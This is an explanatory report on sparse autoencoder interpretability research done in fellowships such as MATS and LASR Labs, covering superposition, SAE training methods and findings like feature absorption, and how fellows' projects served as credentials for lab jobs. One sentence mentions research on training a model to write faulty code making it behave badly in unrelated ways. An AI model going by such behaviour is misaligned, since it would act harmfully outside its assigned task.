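# Careers after fellowship research on sparse autoencoders

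## Sparse autoencoders, fellowships and the question about careers

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine a neural network's internal activations and weights to learn how it computes its outputs. One of their best-known tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that reconstructs a model's activations from a few features in a large dictionary. Between 2022 and 2025, many newcomers to AI safety did their first research on SAEs during short funded fellowships, especially at a programme called MATS. Some then joined interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are frontier labs (companies that train the most capable general AI models). Others went to the startup Goodfire, nonprofits, government or independent research, and some did not find a position of this kind. It is an open question whether the fellowships mattered more for their research findings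 or for the staff they supplied.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer. The list for one piece of a word at one layer is called an activation vector, and in many layers each number in it is the output of one neuron. Interpreting a model one neuron at a time mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

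The usual explanation is superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. These features interfere with one another, so when one is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, because few are then active at the same time.

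*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a tiny network that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

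*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents three features as directions in a plane, 120° apart. If only one feature is active, reading along its direction returns its full value, while reading along each of the other two returns minus one half of it. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes those two false readings, so the recovery is exact. If all three features are equally active, they cancel to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that state from one where no feature is active.

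Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, even though the features themselves do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got neurons they could not interpret cleanly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether the superposition hypothesis, on which SAEs rest, is fundamentally true or only useful.

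### How an SAE rebuilds an activation vector

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and returns one number for every entry in the dictionary, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each of those numbers by the direction of its feature and adds up the results. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used, this takes two lines:

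c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of the matrix M is the direction of one feature, b is a set of learned offsets, c holds the feature activations, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The encoder and decoder both use M here, whereas Bricken and colleagues gave them separate matrices. The number of rows is the dictionary size. Cunningham and colleagues express it as a ratio R to the length of the vector, so R = 2 on a vector of 512 numbers gives 1,024 features. Bricken and colleagues tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

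Training adjusts M and b to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by α, a number the researcher picks. A larger α leaves fewer features active and makes the rebuilt vector less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every row of M, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by pairing tiny activations with very long rows. When they varied α, they found a smooth trade-off, which they took as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists.

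A made-up example shows what the penalty does. A layer of three neurons has the activation vector (3, 7, 4). The dictionary has five entries of length 1: a direction for French text, (0.6, 0.8, 0), a direction for legal language, (0, 0.6, 0.8), and three entries that each copy one neuron. The neuron copies can reconstruct the vector perfectly by firing at 3, 7 and 4, for a penalty of 14α. The French and legal directions can also reconstruct it perfectly by each firing at 5, because (3, 4, 0) + (0, 3, 4) = (3, 7, 4), for a penalty of 10α. In this second reconstruction, 4 of the middle neuron's 7 comes from French and 3 from legal language. Since both reconstructions have zero error, the lower penalty makes "a French legal text" the preferred description.

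The encoder has to recover the feature strengths in a single step, which is harder. Reading along the French direction gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.4, which is 2.4 too high because the legal direction overlaps with the French one. An offset of −2.4 corrects this. But on a French text with no legal content, the reading is already the correct 5, and the same offset reduces it to 2.6. A real SAE makes such compromises across thousands of features, so some error always remains. The error can be large. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test that replaced part of GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

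A sparse autoencoder's training loss doesn't measure whether its features are meaningful. After training, a person or another model examines the texts that activate a feature and proposes a label, such as "French" or "legal language". A low loss doesn't guarantee that a feature can be described well.

The technique is older than its use on language models. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, traces the autoencoder with this penalty back to work on images by Coates and Ng in 2011. So neither the fellowships nor today's labs invented the basic technique. In 2022, it was still an open question whether it would extract readable features from a language model.

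### What a research fellowship is

A research fellowship in AI safety is a funded, fixed-term position in which a newcomer does a project under an experienced researcher. Fellows do not earn a degree and are not guaranteed a job afterward. They leave with the project's output, usually a paper, an online post or a piece of software, and with the contacts they made.

MATS, whose name once stood for ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, began in late 2021. In 2025 it ran two ten-week programmes in Berkeley. The current programme lasts twelve weeks and has offices in Berkeley and London. Each fellow (a "scholar" in older documents) belongs to a stream, the group that works under one mentor or mentor team. Fellows can then apply for an extension of 6 to 12 more months of funded research, and MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* puts the acceptance rate above 80%. For the winter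 2027 cohort, MATS offers a $6,400 monthly stipend, housing, and up to $16,000 a month of computing on technical tracks. Many mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other places where fellows might later want jobs.

Three other programmes often appear in the same careers, and they differ more than their similar advertising suggests. LASR Labs runs for 13 weeks in London and puts participants into teams of three or four, each of which writes one paper with a supervisor. ARENA is a course of four to five weeks for about 30 people, with no stipend and only one week of project work. Its alumni often go on to MATS or LASR Labs. The Anthropic Fellows Program, run by a frontier lab, was planned as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and has taken more than 200 since early 2025. Fellows work for four months under the company's own researchers, and over 35% of those from past cohorts have joined the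 company full-time, according to Anthropic. This rate is not a good guide to outcomes at MATS, an independent nonprofit, because Anthropic is an employer trying out candidates on its own projects.

### Who counts as an SAE alumnus

An SAE alumnus is a former fellow who produced a paper, post or tool on sparse autoencoders during a fellowship. The definition is narrow because figures for MATS alumni as a whole mostly cover other fellows. MATS counts 631 participants since late 2021, and their topics have ranged from AI governance to biosecurity. For the summer 2024 cohort of about 90 fellows, MATS lists SAE papers by at least six: Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann, Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager.

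Author lists are a poor guide to who was a fellow. The 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues has five authors, but MATS's record of the paper lists only one of them, Hoagy Cunningham, as a fellow. This matches the acknowledgements, which credit MATS with helping Cunningham and list grants from other funders for two co-authors. On this evidence, the paper accounts for one SAE alumnus, though a co-author could still qualify through another project. A later paper by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues has eight authors, three of them named as fellows. The other five include two researchers who were already established in the field, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Lee Sharkey, then at Apollo Research, a safety research organisation in London.

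Fellows who did other research on the insides of models are easy to mistake for SAE alumni. Wes Gurnee was a MATS fellow, but his paper with Nanda and colleagues, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trains sparse probes. These are simple classifiers that test whether a few neurons carry a concept the researcher has named in advance, whereas an SAE is not given a list of concepts. Nina Panickssery, a fellow in summer 2023, wrote a paper on steering a model by adding vectors to its activations and then joined Anthropic as a research scientist. She went from a fellowship to a frontier lab, but her case isn't evidence about careers after SAE research.

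The other group is mentors and other established researchers who changed employer. Jeff Wu, for example, was on OpenAI's automated interpretability team in 2023 and at Anthropic by January 2025, a move that can be explained without a fellowship. When a mentor who has co-written fellows' papers makes such a move, someone counting carelessly can wrongly credit the programme with the hire.

People also move between roles. Joseph Bloom, an SAE alumnus, was a MATS fellow under Nanda and wrote SAE Lens, software for training and studying SAEs. In January 2025 Bloom was at Decode Research, a nonprofit that builds interpretability tools. Bloom has also mentored at LASR Labs, and in 2026 MATS lists Bloom as head of model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Someone with a career like this is counted once, as an alumnus, with a date for each post.

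### Two accounts of what the fellowships did

MATS says on the same page that its fellows helped develop new research agendas, with sparse autoencoders listed first, and that its alumni found jobs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, among many others. Its statements of purpose emphasize training people more than producing research. MATS's *Program Overview*, written for the 2024 cohorts, gives the main goal as helping scholars develop as AI safety researchers, and the call for winter 2027 mentions a bottleneck in the talent pipeline. But a program meant to train people can also produce good science, so these statements don't establish what effect MATS has had.

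If the fellowships mainly advanced the science, fellows should have published their results before the labs published the same thing. Other researchers should have used those results, by building on the methods, running the software or changing course after a negative finding. The labs also should not have been producing the same results in parallel. If a lab releases a near-identical result a month after a fellow does, the fellow's work advanced the field by about a month, however good it was. This last condition is the hardest to check, because labs do not publish everything they try.

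If the fellowships mainly supplied staff, hiring should follow mentors and credentials more closely than findings. A fellow from a well-connected stream with a solid paper should do well whether the paper praised or criticized SAEs, and fellows who worked on other topics with the same mentor should do about as well. LASR Labs openly offers a credential, promising participants "a published result and evidence that you can do research". Fellowship alumni should also make up a visible share of the interpretability teams. Two alumni on a team of fifty would be weak evidence that the fellowships helped build it.

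Even a large share would not show the fellowship's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the fellowship. Programmes that choose strong applicants will have successful alumni whether or not they teach them anything. Some alumni would have joined the same team anyway, perhaps a year later.

Both accounts can be true. A paper that other researchers build on is also good to show an employer, and the balance may have shifted from discovery towards recruitment after 2023.

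The claim that the fellowships "carried one method into industry" goes further than either account. It requires that a team took up SAEs, or some improvement to them, because alumni brought the knowledge. The order of events at Anthropic fits this poorly. In September 2022, Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the company, named dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, as one way to deal with superposition. Bricken and colleagues report that the company went on to explore it, and that outside groups took up the SAE independently in response to the 2022 paper. They also describe their own SAE as similar to one in an earlier report by Sharkey and two co-authors. Ideas were therefore moving in both directions between the company and outsiders before any wave of hiring. For the claim to hold at Anthropic, alumni must have brought something the company lacked, such as a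 better training method or a test that its own SAEs failed.

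## How a fellowship project became a qualification for a job

MATS does not award degrees, so employers have to judge fellows by their projects and their mentors' opinions of them. A well-documented example is the stream run by Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. According to *Neel Nanda*, the MATS page that advertises the stream, he has worked with about 60 fellows. Until early 2025, he mainly wanted them to work on sparse autoencoders.

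### Selection in Nanda's stream

In August 2025 Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a mechanistic interpretability problem of their choice. They could take up to two more hours to write a summary. He wanted to see a hypothesis, evidence for and against it, and a clear account of what the applicant had learned. He encouraged applicants to use language models for coding and writing because he wanted to know how well each applicant would do with the tools a researcher would have.

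Nanda planned to admit about 32 people to a paid five-week online phase. They would spend three weeks part-time on reading, talks and small projects, then two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. He would choose about eight of them, based largely on the sprints, for a 12-week phase in Berkeley from January to March 2026. There, each pair would meet him for an hour and a half a week and write a paper as co-first authors. Fellows could then continue for another 3 to 12 months to finish the paper and sometimes write a second.

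Eight places for 32 people is an acceptance rate of 25%. In winter 2023–24, Nanda took 10 of 30, or 33%. The share of applicants who reached the online phase is harder to work out, because Nanda announced the 2025 numbers before anyone had applied, and MATS's report on the earlier cohort doesn't count applicants to his stream separately. That cohort drew 429 applicants, and individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of theirs. If Nanda was within that range, he had at most about 385 applicants for his ten final places, and at least 8% of them reached the online phase. This bound is rough and doesn't apply to 2025.

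Competition for MATS as a whole has increased. It accepted 15% of applicants in winter 2023–24. In summer 2026, about 120 of about 2,200 applicants received offers, or roughly 5%. The 2026 numbers come from an unsigned analysis of MATS (2026) selection data, dated 10 May 2026. Its writer was probably someone at MATS or working for it, because they had its application records and mentor evaluations and made recommendations for the next round. They probably also had help from an AI, because the section *A7 — How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* refers to a CLAUDE.md file, which normally holds instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. The analysis's tables are safer to use than its written conclusions, some of which don't match the tables.

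Nanda's choices differ from those MATS makes. *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, another part of the analysis, covers 23 of his trainees who also went through MATS's general selection in 2026. Fourteen of them failed the stage at which a language model scores applications against a rubric. Mentors still ranked eight of those 14 (57%) as candidates, almost the same rate as for the nine who passed. They ranked none of 892 other applicants to the empirical research track who failed at that stage. This difference may not mean that mentors valued the online training highly, because Nanda may have ranked some of the eight himself and mentors never saw most of the 892 applications.

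Of the people who left after the online phase in the summer 2025 cohort, five found another MATS mentor, and eight to ten wrote papers based on their sprints with Nanda's help. Someone could therefore get a paper out of the stream without being one of its eight fellows.

Many of the people Nanda selected had little to show an interpretability employer before the fellowship. His four most recent cohorts as of August 2025 had 33 members, including nine PhD students or recent graduates in machine learning, seven undergraduates and five former software engineers. Five of the eight fellows in summer 2025 had minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability, so a conference paper added a lot to their CVs. Other fellows already had several good interpretability papers, and an employer could have judged them without the fellowship.

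### The extension and who paid for it

The main programme was often too short to produce a finished paper. In winter 2023–24 it lasted ten weeks, and at the end more than 60% of fellows still named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety. In interviews for *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, fellows who stayed on said they had only begun to build momentum by the end of the main programme. Many said the extension was often the only time they produced work that outsiders could assess.

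Admission to that extension depended on the mentor's endorsement, the quality of a research plan and, usually, money from outside MATS. The money generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's long-term future, or from Open Philanthropy, a large funder. MATS required every fellow to write a research plan halfway through the programme, and many reused parts of it in their grant applications. The Long-Term Future Fund supported 30 of the 42 fellows who applied to it. Five others already had grants they could use.

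MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied for the extension, or 72% of applicants and 57% of the cohort of 63. MATS treated a grant as an outside evaluation of the fellow's research, so most fellows who continued had persuaded a funder as well as a mentor. One of the funders, Open Philanthropy, also paid for MATS itself, so the funders were not completely independent of the program.

For the extension that starts in December 2026, MATS relies on the mentor's evaluation and its own review of the proposed research, and offers six months of funding by default. Fellows no longer have to win a grant first, which spares them a funding gap but also removes one independent check on their work.

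The extension also gives fellows paid time to look for a job. In *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice*, a fellow from the January–March 2026 cohort advises newcomers to apply for jobs during the extension rather than the main programme, because applications and interview practice take time away from the project. MATS is happy for fellows to end the extension early if they find full-time work.

### What an employer can learn from the result

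Nanda described a paper as "a portable credential" in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He meant that good work counts wherever the author did it, if someone takes the time to see that it is good. He said frontier labs mainly look for engineering skill and research ability, especially proven experience.

An employer can see from a paper which problem the fellow worked on, whether the experiments test the claim and whether the fellow is honest about the limitations. Nanda warned that experienced researchers, who are often the people hiring, think less of authors who hype weak results. If the fellow trained an SAE on an open model and published the code, the employer can also rerun the experiment. Software such as Joseph Bloom's SAE Lens gives even more evidence, because an interpretability team can use it in its own work before meeting the author.

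Papers are weaker evidence of engineering skill. Nanda distinguished the quick, small-scale coding that is often enough for independent research from the ability to work in a codebase shared by hundreds of people, which is hard to learn outside a technology company. Most of the 16 fellows from the 2024 extension who filled in an exit survey were worried about technical requirements, such as the three to five years of engineering experience that top labs asked for. A paper with two co-first authors also doesn't show which of them did which work.

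A mentor's reference draws on twelve weekly meetings of an hour and a half, or 18 hours with each pair, on top of the sprint. The mentor sees how fellows choose between experiments, react when a result turns out to be wrong and decide to drop an idea. An interviewer can hardly observe any of this in an afternoon. But Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he often doesn't read his fellows' code, so a reference from him should be good evidence of someone's research judgement and much weaker evidence of their programming.

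The fellow who wrote the 2026 retrospective had no PhD, no formal research experience and no first-author paper at a leading conference. The fellow argues that for someone in that position, working to earn a good reference is "far more valuable" than applying for jobs. This is one person's view, from a stream that did not focus on SAEs, but it fits how MATS mentors choose people. According to the 2026 analysis, references from AI safety organisations were more strongly associated with selection than any other kind of reference.

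Watching people work also seems to reveal things that their applications do not. The analysis compares what MATS knew about fellows when they applied with their mentors' later ratings. The application data explained 8% of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34% in another and 26% in a third. The writer's summary gives "at most ~25%", which is too low for two of the three. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to the later ratings. This may be partly because MATS admitted few people with low scores, which makes any relation harder to detect among fellows.

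Mentors scored fellows on four separate qualities, but a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation in their ratings. If references work the same way, an employer learns more from them about how highly a mentor thinks of someone than about what that person is good at.

### What alumni credit

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked its alumni how the programme had helped them, and 123 responded. They most often mentioned increased research or technical skill (32 mentions). Other answers included a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24), a reference from their mentor (21) and one-to-one support from MATS staff (13).

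The 2026 analysis concludes from these numbers that connections and a stronger résumé "dominate the list" and that alumni name skill less often. But skill comes first in the table. The conclusion holds only if résumé, connections and reference are added together, for a total of 75 mentions against 32 for skill. That compares three answers with one, and a person who gave all three would count three times.

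Fellows' accounts from other cohorts make both kinds of benefit believable. In winter 2023–24, fellows' average rating of their own technical skills rose by about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale between the start and end of the programme. The median fellow also gained five professional contacts they could ask for advice. Such contacts can improve the research too. The 2026 fellow dropped two ideas after learning in casual conversation that other people were already working on them.

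The survey cannot show whether skill or credentials got people hired. Alumni chose whether to respond, and the writer warns that engaged and successful alumni are overrepresented. The survey covers every research topic and doesn't report results for SAE alumni separately. Alumni also may not know why an employer picked them. The employment data on the same page are even less reliable. They place all 18 respondents from the most recent group at a frontier lab, which is not believable for people who had barely finished the main programme.

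### Why SAE projects fitted a short fellowship

Interpretability was the largest topic at MATS in this period. It featured in 52% of fellows' presentations at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme and filled the first day of a two-day symposium. Mechanistic interpretability alone featured in 37%, a share that MATS then planned to reduce. These figures don't show how many projects involved SAEs, but Nanda's trainees that winter had a lecture on SAEs and a reading group on *Towards Monosemanticity*, which had come out only months before.

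One project from a two-week MATS sprint shows why the method was practical for beginners. The trainee applied SAEs to attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another. Each head compares two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, to determine which earlier words matter. The SAEs were trained on these vectors in GPT-2 small and an even smaller two-layer model. Depending on the training settings, between 20% and nearly 100% of the features that were ever active had a recognisable meaning. Both models were open and small, the method already existed, and the question was narrow enough for two weeks.

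Shared software removed much of the remaining work. *Training SAEs*, Decode Research's tutorial for SAE Lens, has the user fill in a list of settings and start training with one command. The settings include the learning rate, the amount of text and the weight of the sparsity penalty (the α in the loss function). A fellow could change one setting, train again and compare the results without first building a training system.

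Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people can start in mechanistic interpretability with the computing power of a free online notebook and get quick feedback from their experiments. He had found that newcomers with only weekly supervision could often produce a top conference paper in three or four months.

Finishing a project can be expensive even if starting it was cheap. The 2026 fellow had thought a salary would cover experiments, but changed their mind during the programme. MATS budgeted $1,000 per fellow per week for computing, or $12,000 over 12 weeks, and the fellow's team of two asked for another $3,000. Some reinforcement learning projects cost over $40,000. These were not SAE projects, and two years had passed since the SAE boom, so these figures don't show what an SAE paper cost in 2024. But they make it doubtful that most newcomers could have done publishable work on free computing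 alone.

SAEs also left many small questions open. Nanda listed some in *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*, his February 2025 call for applicants. Why does an SAE learn some concepts and not others? Why do some features activate on more than 10% of words and word pieces, when features are supposed to activate rarely? How much better are Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones? A pair of fellows could work on one such question without waiting for another pair to finish. Fellows could also extend existing results. For example, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues automated a test of SAE quality by replacing its human judge with a language model.

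AI agents are also suited to questions like these, which have a score to improve. A fellow from a later MATS cohort had Anthropic's model Claude work on an SAE benchmark overnight, and it raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.95. F1 combines the share of true features that an SAE finds with the share of its finds that are correct. A small improvement to an SAE is therefore weaker evidence of a newcomer's ability than it was in 2024.

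The fellows' accounts support part of this explanation. Those who did interpretability research in the 2024 extension praised Nanda's training phase and the available software and tutorials, especially TransformerLens, a library for examining a model's activations. They commonly struggled with research methods and the details of machine learning, and less with basic programming. So shared tools helped, but so did unusually good teaching, which was not specific to SAEs. These fellows also needed an extension, which is evidence against the idea that the projects fitted a ten-week programme. A fellow could get an SAE project going very quickly, but usually needed longer to turn it into a paper.

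The mentor's interests are another explanation. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the number of young people he was mentoring. Garriga-Alonso has also been a MATS mentor and saw this up close, though his post offers an opinion rather than a measurement. Nanda's February 2025 call partly supports this view. He wrote that SAE projects had been his main interest in earlier rounds, and in August he told applicants he would be more excited about work that matched his interests.

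Events in 2025 help to separate the two explanations, because Nanda's interest in SAEs cooled while open models, shared software and small questions all remained available. In February he was "comparatively less excited" about SAEs and thought them unlikely to be a "silver bullet". He would still supervise SAE projects, preferably ones that examined the method's basic flaws or compared it rigorously with simpler alternatives. By August he was fairly pessimistic about completely reverse engineering a model. He called SAEs useful but said it was easy to waste effort on them when a simpler method would work, and he advised applicants to try the obvious method first.

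The topics Nanda's fellows studied had also broadened. By the middle of the summer 2025 programme, some were studying how models reason step by step, and others why training a model to write faulty code can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. The practical advantages of SAEs made so many short projects possible, but Nanda's priorities seem to better explain why fellows chose SAEs. The selection process and the goal of a conference paper stayed much the same after he stopped favouring the method, and a newcomer in his stream could still earn a paper and a reference without training an SAE.

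## What fellows contributed to the science of sparse autoencoders

The best-known SAE paper with a fellow among its authors is also one of the earliest, and a frontier lab published much the same result within weeks. Later fellowship papers mostly tested SAEs and found faults in them, though a few introduced better training methods. Labs worked on the same problems in the same months, sometimes with the same people, so assigning credit requires checking author lists and acknowledgements as well as dates.

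### Two SAE papers within weeks

In September 2023, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models. They worked mainly on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. A training run used 5 to 50 million activation vectors and took less than an hour on one graphics processor, so people could do it without a lab's support.

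They then had to show that the features were interpretable. Following a procedure from OpenAI, they gave GPT-4 five text fragments on which a feature was strongly active and asked it to describe the feature. GPT-3.5 used the description to predict how active the feature would be in ten more fragments, half of them random. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, so some descriptions were useless. On average, though, SAE features scored higher than single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions and two standard statistical methods for breaking up data. The advantage shrank in later layers, and by layer 4 one of the statistical methods, independent component analysis, did about as well.

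A second experiment tested whether the features affect what the model does. If Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives someone a snack, the model should predict "Bob". The researchers ran the model on the same sentence with Vanessa in place of Bob, copied some of the feature activations from that run into the run on the original sentence, and measured how close the predictions came to those for Vanessa. To get equally close, they needed to copy fewer SAE features than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. That result covers only one task, and the SAEs lost information. When the researchers replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, rose from 25 to 40.

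Cunningham, the only MATS fellow on the paper, was an equal lead author with Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs. All three listed EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, as an affiliation, and the project got its computing through the group. The paper cites the earlier report by Sharkey and two co-authors as its motivation, so the project also grew partly out of work done outside the fellowship.

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October 2023. In it, Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer, but in much more detail than Cunningham and colleagues had studied theirs. They trained on 8 billion data points, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues, and found that more data made features sharper. The earlier paper had been limited by features that never became active, which were common in MLP layers, the parts of a model that contain its neurons. Bricken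 and colleagues addressed this problem by periodically resetting such dead features to match data that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

The two groups were in contact, although Bricken and colleagues call the outside work independent. Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to the Anthropic paper, had commented on an earlier version of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues. Because the results came so close together, the fellow's paper brought the basic finding forward by a few weeks at most. It probably made a more lasting contribution by providing code and using models that anyone could download.

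### Features with gaps

Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that features split as an SAE's dictionary grows. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three narrower features in a larger SAE. Splitting does little harm if the narrow features together cover everything the broad one did. A team at LASR Labs found a more harmful version and named it feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024).

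Suppose a model has one direction for words that start with S and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". The second never appears without the first. A researcher would want both features to fire on "short", and if each fires at 1, the sparsity penalty is 2α. But the SAE can instead learn a "short" feature that points halfway between the two directions and fires alone. This feature needs a strength of √2 to reproduce both parts, so the penalty is about 1.41α. Both solutions give a perfect reconstruction, so training favours the one with the lower penalty. The "starts with S" feature then fires on most S-words but not on "short", and a researcher who looks only at the texts where it fires won't notice the exception.

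Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy SAE with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when the researchers made one feature occur only alongside another. They also proved mathematically that absorption lowers the training loss.

They then found a real case in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its open Gemma 2 models. One feature detects words that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's direction lines up with "starts with S" only about a fifth as well as the main feature's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of the S information. After the researchers removed the S component from the "short" feature, it no longer had a significant effect on the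 model's answer about the first letter.

"A is for Absorption" reported absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of open ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. This matters for safety because a feature that seems to track deception could miss cases that a narrower feature has absorbed. The finding is also one of the clearest fellowship results on SAEs. All four lead authors gave LASR Labs as an affiliation, and later papers adopted the paper's term and its test for absorption.

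MATS fellows and their co-authors made a different criticism. Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's true features, a complete list of concepts that cannot be divided further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

The first, stitching, inserts features from a large SAE into a smaller one trained on the same activations. If the reconstruction improves, the feature carries information that the small SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the small SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. The team compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on GPT-2 small and found both kinds of feature. When they doubled the size of an SAE, only about a third of the features in the larger one represented anything new.

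The second paper trains a small SAE on the feature directions of another SAE. This "meta-SAE" split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Such compound features form because of the sparsity penalty. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, and a blue square then activates two of them. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. This lowers the penalty, but the dictionary no longer has a feature for "blue".

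Leask and colleagues leave open whether true units exist, and recommend choosing whatever dictionary size suits the task. They sorted features into new and old using similarity cut-offs picked after exploring the data, 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma, so the one-third figure is approximate. The evidence that both kinds exist is stronger, because adding new features and swapping old ones each improved the reconstruction on average.

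### New training methods

In 2024, labs made most of the basic changes to how SAEs enforce sparsity. The original penalty grows with the strength of every active feature, so an SAE learns to underestimate those strengths. Google DeepMind's gated SAE, from spring 2024, separates detecting whether a feature is active from estimating its strength. OpenAI's TopK SAE, from June, drops the penalty and keeps the k strongest features for each token (a word or part of a word). Google DeepMind's JumpReLU SAE, from July, learns a threshold for each feature and sets anything below it to zero. Labs could also study their own commercial models. Anthropic published SAE results for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, which outsiders could not have done because the company doesn't release the model's weights.

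TopK uses the same number of features for every token, however much information the token carries. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to the whole batch instead of to each token. With a batch of 4,096 tokens and an average of 32 features per token, the SAE keeps the 131,072 strongest activations, regardless of which tokens they belong to. Some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80.

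On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK and JumpReLU and preserved the model's predictions better. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, it still beat TopK. It also reconstructed activations more accurately than JumpReLU at every setting, but preserved predictions better only with 16 active features, the fewest the team tried. Its clearest advantage is that a researcher can set the average number of active features directly, while JumpReLU needs repeated training runs to reach a target.

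Bussmann and colleagues thank MATS for facilitating their work on BatchTopK, though the method is a modification of OpenAI's. After training, BatchTopK replaces its batch rule with a fixed threshold, which makes it a form of Google DeepMind's JumpReLU. Nanda co-wrote both the BatchTopK and JumpReLU papers. Other researchers have since used BatchTopK in settings very different from the original. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies it to a drug discovery model, and every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it.

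Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are an answer to absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, borrowed the nesting from earlier work on other kinds of representation. The first 2,048 features have to rebuild the activation vector on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Apart from a small term that keeps features from dying, the loss is the sum of the five errors:

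L = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², for m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. Suppose "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" comes later. If the broad feature didn't fire on "short", the first group would lose the S information and its error would rise. This loss therefore penalizes absorption in a way the ordinary loss doesn't.

On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features, Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. They needed one feature to detect a first letter, while BatchTopK spread the information over three. Their reconstructions explained 70% of the variation in activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and training took about 50% longer. That's a good trade for someone who wants to interpret the features. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*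 (2025) points out that the design doesn't guarantee the same useful features from one training run to the next.

The Matryoshka paper does not list MATS among its funders, but it is largely the work of alumni, since Bussmann and Adam Karvonen had been MATS fellows and Nanda was the last author. An earlier version, from December 2024, listed Bussmann, Leask and Nanda as authors. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) extended the paper's code for its own synthetic experiments.

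### Transcoders and the route back to Anthropic

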